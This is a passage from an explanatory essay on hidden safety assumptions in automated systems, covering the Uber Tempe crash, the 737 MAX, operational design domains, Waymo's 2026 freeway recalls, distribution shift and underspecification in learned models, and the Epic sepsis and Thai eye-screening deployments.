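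Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It also made the Volvo's own safety systems available again. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate is plausible because the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

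### Officers directing traffic

One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

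Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of the officer and then moved off, although neither gives this sequence. If that is right, the software depended on the assumption that an officer remains visible while an instruction applies. Human drivers know that an order to stop still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. As in Tempe, the software may have had the information it needed and then stopped using it.

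Making the car remember the instruction would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an officer stops a car, and a truck then blocks the car's view of the officer for ten seconds. When the truck moves, the officer may still be holding the car, may be waving it on, or may have left. In the first two cases, the car can respond to what it sees. If the officer has left, a car that keeps waiting will block the junction, but one that assumes the order has lapsed may drive into crossing traffic. The car could ask remote staff, if they are not already overloaded.

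Software also has to determine who has the authority to direct a car. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer sends it onto a highway it may not use. Checking for a police uniform is not enough, because city workers direct traffic too. A partial solution is for the car to stop for almost anyone who tells it to, since stopping usually does little harm, but to require much better evidence of authority before it passes a red light. People could abuse this rule to trap a robotaxi, so it would need limits.

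Hogan expects engineers to solve such cases only as they come up. That seems too pessimistic, because Hogan's own questions show that people can anticipate some of them. A police officer could probably list many more, including what officers assume about drivers. For example, an officer who sees a car stop may turn to face the other traffic, reasonably assuming that the car will stay there.

Waymo completed its software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall, but this does not prove that the update solved the problem. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier fix to keep its vehicles from passing stopped school buses failed, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed that fix.

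### The argument from human backup

Designers who know that a machine will sometimes fail may accept this because "a human will catch it". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. The person understands the problem well enough to choose the right action.
3. There is enough time left to act.
4. The person has controls that can prevent the harm.

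All four have to be true on the same occasion. With N, U, T and M for the premises in that order, the probability that the person catches a failure is

P(caught) = P(N) × P(U given N) × P(T given N and U) × P(M given N, U and T)

If each factor is 90%, the person catches only about 66% of failures. The factors also have to reflect the conditions the failure creates, which can be very different from those in a calm test.

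Tempe is the clearest case against the first premise, because the operator was not watching. Greater reliability may make this problem worse, because somebody who has seen no fault for a month has much less reason to keep watching than somebody who has to correct the car every ten minutes. The 737 MAX crews could tell that something was wrong, because the captain's control column was shaking and the nose kept dropping. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, remote staff may not notice a mistake unless the car sends them a request for help.

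The 737 MAX crews noticed a problem but still had to work out which procedure to use. The NTSB cites research finding that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond more slowly or deal with the wrong thing first. It compares the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that their airspeed probes were blocked.

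On the 737 MAX, the false reading that triggered MCAS also produced the alerts that made MCAS harder to diagnose. This is a common-cause failure in which the human backup also fails.

Operators may also have to predict what the machine will do. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, rather than whenever the software misclassified something. Even an attentive operator who saw Herzberg would have had to decide whether the car was about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out would have left less time to intervene.

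Time depends heavily on when the person starts paying attention. The car in Tempe was travelling at about 19.9 metres per second before it slowed, and police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance is

19.9 × 1.5 + 19.9² / (2 × 9) ≈ 30 + 22 = 52 metres

The car covered that distance in about 2.6 seconds, so such a driver could have stopped in time after noticing Herzberg three seconds before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. This fits the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

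The Lion Air crew had several minutes to diagnose the fault, but they had to keep dealing with its effects at the same time. Each time they finished correcting the stabilizer, MCAS moved it again about five seconds later.

The Ethiopian crew's experience bears on the fourth premise. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA had issued an emergency order requiring pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there if this fault occurred. According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But MCAS had already left the aircraft badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The switches had also disconnected the electric trim, which the pilots could otherwise have used to relieve that force. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again, and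 MCAS soon pushed the nose down again.

An officer at a junction may be even worse off. The officer can notice a robotaxi's mistake, understand it and have time to respond, but cannot correct it if hand signals are the only control available and the car is failing to respond to them.

### When people rescue a system

People also save machines from conditions that nobody modelled. On the flight before the accident, a different crew flew the Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor fault. The captain's control column shook for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After several pushes, the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor. When he restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately. He cut it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

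Boeing had never simulated this combination of alerts, but the crew managed with three checklists and a pair of switches. Returning the switches to normal was in effect an experiment, and from the result they learned that they had found the right control. Software could have handled the situation only if its designers had foreseen a false angle-of-attack reading or given it a more general way to test its own diagnosis.

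Three crews, one of them successful, are far too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed. Accident reports also probably undercount rescues, because a flight that lands safely may never be investigated. So the accidents do not show that people are poor backups in general, and removing people could easily make some systems more dangerous.

The accidents are evidence against basing a safety claim on an operator's untested ability to prevent an accident. Suppose a machine creates a dangerous situation once in 100,000 trips, and the operator catches 66% of these. Accidents then happen about once in 290,000 trips, which is a useful improvement. But if the designers had assumed that operators catch 99.9%, they would have expected one accident in 100 million trips and might have decided that a second sensor was unnecessary.

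Designers can make a rescue more likely by testing operators with realistic faults, including all the alerts those faults trigger, and by giving operators controls that still work late in the emergency. Designers should also plan for operators responding wrongly. The NTSB says experts in the industry generally agree that an aircraft's design should limit the consequences of any human error.

When an operator recovers from a fault, later trips are safer only if the people responsible for the machine find out what went wrong. After the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. The NTSB's summary of the conversation does not mention the stabilizer moving by itself.

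## Stated operating limits

Designers who cannot count on a person to catch a machine's mistakes can restrict the conditions in which it runs. A lift has a maximum load, the A320 had a tailwind limit for landing, and a robotaxi is limited to stated roads, hours and weather. Engineers can exclude snow instead of showing that a robotaxi is safe in it, but they then have to show that the robotaxi never drives in snow, which depends on further assumptions about forecasts, maps and sensors.

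### The operational design domain

Engineers call the stated set of conditions for an automated vehicle its operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard for levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering association. SAE first published J3016 in 2014 and added the ODD in a 2016 revision. The 2021 edition defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. One of the standard's examples is a feature designed for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, on roads in good condition and not under construction.

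The ODD also separates the two highest levels of automation. A Level 4 system drives without human backup inside its ODD, while a Level 5 system can do so almost anywhere a person could drive.

An ODD records what engineers intended a system to handle, which may differ from what it handles safely. American companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA on a form that includes a question about whether the vehicle was within its ODD. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of one such form, records a collision between a driverless Waymo and a passenger car on a freeway in clear weather. Waymo answered yes. Keeping within the limits was therefore not enough to prevent a crash, though the answer does not settle who was at fault.

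Later standards give companies a common vocabulary for writing an ODD. ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, uses the same three groups and lists road works among temporary structures. A company can then write "freeways, up to 65 mph, no road works", and a regulator can compare that with another company's limits.

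### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the harm a vehicle can do when nothing in it has broken. It covers designs that are inadequate for some conditions, and foreseeable misuse by people. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.) ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are illustrations:

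| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops at an ordinary red light | Engineers have learned that the car may drive through a certain kind of closure |
| **Unknown** | The car safely passes a strange vehicle that nobody considered | The car would drive through a closure layout that nobody considered |

Engineers are supposed to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can deal with a known hazard by changing the design or by excluding the scenario from the operational design domain (ODD). They must first find an unknown hazard through analysis, simulation or test driving. A project that searches well may therefore list more known hazards for a while, which is a good sign if those hazards already existed.

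Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly, because that would require a list of what is in it. Engineers can estimate how often a vehicle runs into it. If test cars cover n miles without meeting a new hazardous scenario, and such encounters happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about

3 / n per mile

Ten million test miles without a surprise would put the rate of surprises below about three per ten million miles. This holds only if later driving resembles the test driving, so the figure is of little use when the company starts driving in a new city or on a new type of road.

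The four areas also depend on how finely engineers classify operating conditions. Waymo's engineers certainly knew that freeways have construction zones, but they may not have known how their software would respond to a gap between two cones beside merging traffic. A team that marks "construction zones" as a known hazard, and then as a solved one, can overlook the layouts it has never tried.

### The case for limits

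The argument that an operational design domain (ODD) makes a system safe has three premises. The first is that engineers can describe the ODD's boundary so that the system is acceptably safe everywhere inside it. The second is that the system, or the people running it, can tell when conditions are near or past the boundary. The third is that the system can then reach a safe state.

Describing the boundary is harder than listing individual conditions, because conditions combine. An ODD with ten attributes that can each take five values allows 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, and 10,000 tests would reach roughly one in a thousand of them. A car might cope with either a wet road or a low sun alone but lose the lane markings when the sun reflects off the water. Designers can reply that most combinations are harmless and that a cautious boundary removes many dangerous ones at once. Excluding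 all rain, for instance, also excludes rain with a low sun, but it does not exclude a road that is still wet an hour later. Each exclusion also makes the service less useful.

An operational design domain (ODD) cannot list a condition that nobody thought of. If its writers treat everything unlisted as allowed, the car may drive in conditions that nobody has considered. Treating everything unlisted as forbidden is more cautious in principle, but it helps only if the software detects that a condition is unlisted. Detectors of unfamiliar input may help with this, though they can also miss such conditions.

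Some boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD) are easier for a system to detect than others. A county line is fixed, and nightfall is predictable. But a work crew can close a lane on a road that was inside the ODD a minute earlier, putting a car outside the ODD even though it has not crossed a mapped boundary. The software then has to recognise the closure from its sensors in time to respond.

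At 65 mph (29 metres per second), a car that takes one second to respond and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs

29 + 29² / (2 × 3) ≈ 170 metres

to stop. If the software first recognises the closure at 80 metres, the car has to brake at about 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road. It could change lanes instead, if there is a gap in the traffic.

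The error that makes a condition dangerous can also prevent the system from detecting it. If software classifies a closed lane as open, it will also classify the car as still inside its ODD. An instruction to leave the freeway at a construction zone will then not be triggered, because the software has not detected the zone. A separate source of information, such as a list of planned closures, would help if it is correct and the software uses it.

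The third premise concerns the fallback. J3016 calls the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. A car can pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane risks a collision from behind. Waymo programmed its cars to leave the freeway for a nearby road if necessary, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. That plan is sensible in heavy rain, for example, if the exits are open. But if a car has already passed between cones, its exit may also be closed, and there may be workers and machinery ahead.

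Limits can still be useful despite these objections. A rule against all freeway driving satisfies the premises quite well, because the locations of freeways rarely change and a car can plan a route around them before it sets off. The argument is much weaker for conditions that appear without notice in places where the car is allowed to drive.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after its vehicles had driven on California highways for years (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). According to CBT News, the cars used the same software and sensors on freeways as in the city, and Waymo added closed-course tests and simulations for freeway conditions.

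On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had not recognised the signs, and that crews had planned the construction zones in advance. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced mitigations, including improvements to how its cars identify and respond to freeway closures.

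On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A passenger in one of the cars told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a point where the lanes "were kind of all merging", according to The Washington Times (2026). This is consistent with the software reacting to nearby traffic, but a passenger could not have observed how it ranked the hazards.

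Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update was supposed to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, slow down in them and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also told NHTSA that it had changed its operations to identify planned closures and to provide more remote assistance to any car that entered one. The extra assistance suggests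 that Waymo did not expect the software to prevent every entry.

Waymos drove in closed lanes in eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers, who read the later recall documents. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more Waymos then entered freeway lanes that were coned off for construction.

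Sources differ on the date of the last three entries in the recall documents. Rivers gives 9 November. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Long Beach Post. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which would fit 9 November. This is weak evidence, because the article puts a police incident in the same week, and the DMV dates that incident to 6 November.

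There may well have been two groups of three cars, with the Burlingame cars among the eight earlier events and the cars of 9 November making up the three later ones. Rivers mentions both groups without saying how they are related. If there was only one group, its date matters, because entries on 5 November would show nothing about an update released the next day. Waymo's own filing is the better evidence for the date, because the company had little reason to report three failures as coming after its fix if they had come before it.

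On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, a procedure called a traffic break. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The order covers both of the company's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, it filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, while still working on a remedy.

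### How a named condition outlasts its fix

By June, nobody at Waymo could have been unaware of construction zones on freeways. The company had named the hazard, studied it and told a regulator about its remedy, and its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The most likely reason is that the name covers very different physical arrangements:

| Arrangement | What marks the closure | What software has to do |
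|---|---|---|
| Closed ramp, Phoenix | Signs before the ramp | Read the sign and connect it with the right ramp |
| Closed lane, Bay Area | A line of cones with gaps | Treat the gaps as closed, even when traffic makes a gap attractive |
| Traffic break, San Francisco | Moving police vehicles | Stay behind them although the road ahead is clear |

A fix for one row may not help with another. For example, better sign reading would not stop a car from driving between cones. Cones on a freeway usually stand well over a car's length apart, so software that looks for a physically clear path will find many openings. A traffic break may not involve construction. NHTSA's June letter to Waymo was titled *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), whereas the November recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The recall's broader wording seems better because it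 describes what the car must avoid, whatever the reason for the closure.

Recognition is also only part of the problem. Waymo wrote "and/or", so readers can't tell how many of the seven cars in May had detected the construction zone and entered it anyway to avoid something else. A better detector would have helped little with any that had, and engineers would have had to change how the software ranks a closed lane against, for example, a truck merging from the side. The right ranking isn't simple, because entering an empty closed lane may sometimes be the safest way to avoid a crash.

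Public accounts do not make clear whether freeway construction zones were inside the operational design domain (ODD) of Waymo's cars. Either the zones were outside it and the cars failed to detect that they were leaving it, or the zones were inside it and the cars badly handled a condition Waymo had designed them for. The ODD did not prevent the cars from entering the zones in either case, and the answer mainly affects what Waymo should fix.

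The software released in June may still have helped. The published accounts mention no closed-lane events in the 14 weeks between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October. But recall reports list the events that led to a recall and may omit earlier ones. None of the accounts gives the number of freeway miles Waymo's cars drove or the number of closures they passed correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate of entries into closed lanes fell.

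The events also came in clusters, with five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure will tend to make the same mistake, which is the common-cause problem again. The 13 events in April and May may therefore involve only a few closure layouts, and a remedy that works on all 13 could have been tested on only those few.

Waymo and the DMV describe the danger differently. According to Claims Journal, Waymo said that the events arose from unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. In a statement that Wilkins reproduces, it called such recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex environments. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were working. According to KQED,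 the DMV also pointed out that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May.

Both accounts can be accurate, but the absence of collisions is less reassuring than it sounds. If each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-ten chance of causing a collision, eleven independent entries would still pass without one about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). Some cars entered the same closure on the same day, so the entries were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still. "Unusual circumstances" is also a poor defence for a condition that had already caused one recall, although each particular layout may have been unusual. None of this directly shows whether Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall.

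### Narrowing the scope

A company that finds a hazard it cannot yet fix can exclude the affected places, times or weather from its system's operating conditions. Waymo did this with freeways in April, May and November. After the San Antonio flood, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA.

Narrowing the operating limits works fast and doesn't require anyone to understand the cause of a failure. If a car never enters a freeway, it cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether the fault lies in its sign reading, its treatment of cones or its ranking of hazards. The car also avoids freeway hazards that nobody has discovered. Few software fixes do as much, so narrowing the limits is usually the right first response to a serious hazard that engineers do not yet understand.

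Pausing freeway service also has drawbacks. Waymo's cars could previously use freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Trips there will now often take longer, since a 20-mile journey takes 20 minutes at 60 mph but 40 minutes at 30 mph. The cars will also face the risks of streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians instead of the risks of freeways. If some riders drive themselves instead, the overall effect on safety depends on how well they drive.

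A company also stops gaining experience with the conditions it excludes. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car, according to Paoletto. This is probably a reasonable compromise, but it again relies on the assumption that a person will intervene in time, and a small test fleet will encounter fewer unusual closures than thousands of taxis would.

How much protection a narrower operating limit gives depends on whether the company can locate the new boundary. To exclude all freeways, the company needs a map of freeways, and such maps are accurate and change slowly. To exclude only freeways with construction, it needs a current record of every closure. Construction plans can't fully supply that record, because crews may start early, work in a different lane from the one planned, or leave cones out overnight, and police may close a lane after a crash. The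 Phoenix zones were planned in advance, but the cars still entered them, so either the plans did not reach the cars in a usable form or the software did not act on them.

Even a good record can be out of date between updates. Suppose a company refreshes its closure map every 15 minutes, and a car from its fleet passes a certain point every 2 minutes. A closure that begins at a random moment stays off the map for 7.5 minutes on average, long enough for about four cars to reach it. The first car could warn the rest only if its software recognised the closure, in which case it might not have driven in.

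Weather limits depend on forecasts in the same way, and forecasts cover areas much larger than one flooded underpass. A company can add a margin by stopping service whenever heavy rain is possible, but if the margin is wide, it may suspend rides on many days when no road floods. Managers are then more likely to reduce the margin later. A limit that depends on somebody's judgement each evening is also easier to get wrong than one a route planner enforces automatically.

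A company that temporarily narrows the scope must decide when to widen it again. In June, Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing its remedy. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was the second in 2026. This time the DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective actions work, and Paoletto reports that the company will have to prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

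Replaying the closures from April, May and November would be a weak demonstration, because engineers will have used those cases to develop the fix. A stronger one would use closures the developers have never seen, set up by road crews and police officers as they normally would, with missing signs, knocked-over cones and traffic merging alongside.

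## Assumptions inside learned components

Unseen test cases matter even more when software has learned its behaviour from examples, because no engineer wrote down what it should do with a line of cones. A learned component, such as the part of a robotaxi that finds pedestrians in camera images, is a mathematical function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (θ). Engineers collect n examples, each with an input xᵢ, such as an image, and a label yᵢ, such as "pedestrian". A training program then looks for parameters that make the average error small:

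(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

L measures how far the component's answer to example i is from the label. Engineers keep some examples out of training as a test set to measure accuracy.

Jackson's W, S ⊢ R needs a specification S that people can reason about. Engineers may write a requirement for a learned component, such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but its training examples determine how it behaves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the training data as effectively an encoding of the requirements. If nobody in the images is crawling or carrying a wardrobe, the encoding leaves such people out, and there may be no document that mentions the gap.

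Gaps are often easier to see in ordinary code than in learned components. A programmer who handles five types of vehicle has some reason to ask what the program will do with a sixth, and a reviewer can read the list. A classifier, a component that sorts inputs into classes, typically assigns one of its classes to any image it receives, and may do so with high confidence. A reviewer has to notice what is missing from perhaps a million training images to find the gap. That difficulty may help explain why so few of the papers Li and colleagues surveyed stated assumptions about neural networks.

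### Distribution shift

A test score predicts performance in use well only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. Developers often assume that training, test and operational inputs are all drawn independently from one probability distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is any departure from that assumption in use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right about 99% of images taken in dry weather and 80% of those taken in rain. If 2% of the test images show rain, its test score is

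0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 80% = 98.6%

In a city where it rains 30% of the time, the same detector scores

0.70 × 99% + 0.30 × 80% = 93.3%

The detector makes nearly five times as many errors there, although it has not changed. Anyone could have predicted this from separate scores for rain and dry weather, but engineers can only separate the conditions they have thought of.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift by which probabilities change. In the table, x is an input and y is the correct answer.

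| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | The answer for a given input, p(y given x) | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, p(y) | The inputs that go with each answer, p(x given y) | A disease is more common at a new hospital |
| Concept shift | The answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The inputs, p(x) | Doctors adopt a new definition of a disease |

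Hodge and colleagues list ordinary causes of changes in a component's inputs, such as a camera mount that vibrates more as it ages or a car designed for American roads being imported to Britain. An update elsewhere in the system can also change those inputs, much as Waymo's new predictions changed the inputs to its old school-bus rule.

A learned component may fail to recognise inputs that are inside its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the detector may not recognise because only a few training images show them. The detector may also fail on a sign that appears often enough in the data, if engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but left that sign unlearned.

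### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training data can also fail to determine what a component should do. Suppose a component estimates y from two measurements as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are equal in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all make no errors on a test set with the same pattern, but if x₁ is later 10 and x₂ is 0, they give 10, 0 and 5. More data of the same kind would not help anyone choose among them.

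D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly in use. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In one experiment, they compared 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the chance choices made in training, such as the starting parameters. The models scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied widely on corrupted images. Ten models for grading photographs of the retina also varied in performance on pictures from a camera type absent from their training data.

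These experiments distinguish underspecification from poor quality. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* explains that behaviour can vary between training runs even after engineers have dealt with known problems such as badly chosen data. A safety claim must therefore be about one particular trained model. If a company retrains the model, even on the same data, earlier tests on corrupted images or with a new camera are weak evidence about the replacement.

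Recent work suggests that the problem also affects how people choose between models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 paper on medical imaging, adds seed-to-seed variation to the usual statistical comparison and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another. Suppose model A scores one percentage point higher than model B, and the uncertainty from the limited number of test patients is 0.3 points. The lead is then more than three times the uncertainty. If retraining either model with another seed typically moves its score by 0.5 points, the combined uncertainty is

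√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.77 points

and the lead is only 1.3 times as large. Testing more patients reduces the 0.3 but leaves both 0.5s as they are. The lead may be real for these two trained models, but it is poor evidence that method A is better than method B.

Training several models and looking for disagreement can reveal underspecification, as in the retinal example if someone has pictures from the new camera, but it can miss an unstated assumption that the models share. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines a related problem in AI coding models, that of incomplete task descriptions. The researchers gave models ambiguous versions of short programming tasks and collected ten programs per task from each model. On one benchmark, all ten behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. Some of these shared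 readings were presumably right, but the models often missed the intended one. The ambiguity did less damage on two benchmarks whose descriptions included example inputs and outputs. Sampling the same model repeatedly is therefore a weak check on whether an instruction was clear, and including a few worked examples may help more.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between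 December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

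Much of the difference came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Hospitals presumably wanted warnings about sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

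Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, since the two groups had defined sepsis differently. The model could do well against its labels, but its usefulness depended on a hidden assumption that the labels matched what doctors meant by "sepsis". The Michigan result came from one health system, and its definition of sepsis was also a choice. Other outside tests of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

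Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that hospitals train it on local data, using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

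| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | First alerts that were right | Alerts to check per case in the next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had changed the model type, the definition and the local training together, so we can't tell from these figures which change helped most. The same score still meant very different things at different sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

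The figures also leave out some of the sickest arrivals. Epic recommends ignoring scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases fell under that rule. The rule works like an operating limit by keeping unreliable scores away from doctors, who then need another way to find those patients.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google built a system that detected this damage in photographs with more than 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. A specialist's result could take ten weeks, while the system could give one in under ten minutes.

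Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a deep learning system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020), visiting over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google, 2020). Engineers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its rules then sent those patients to a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

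Rejecting an unclear image is a sensible response to an unfamiliar input. The weak assumptions were that most images from the clinic would pass and that a referral would cause little inconvenience. Testing on archived good images could not reveal either problem, but a week of photographs from one clinic probably would have. Beede and colleagues changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed a rejected image alongside the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary journeys.

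The image analysis itself performed well in a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients at nine sites, reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening damage and the specialists who checked its images detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The rejected images therefore do not prove that the system could not work outside a laboratory. But the trial excluded patients if neither eye could be photographed, so its accuracy figures do not cover everyone who comes to a clinic.

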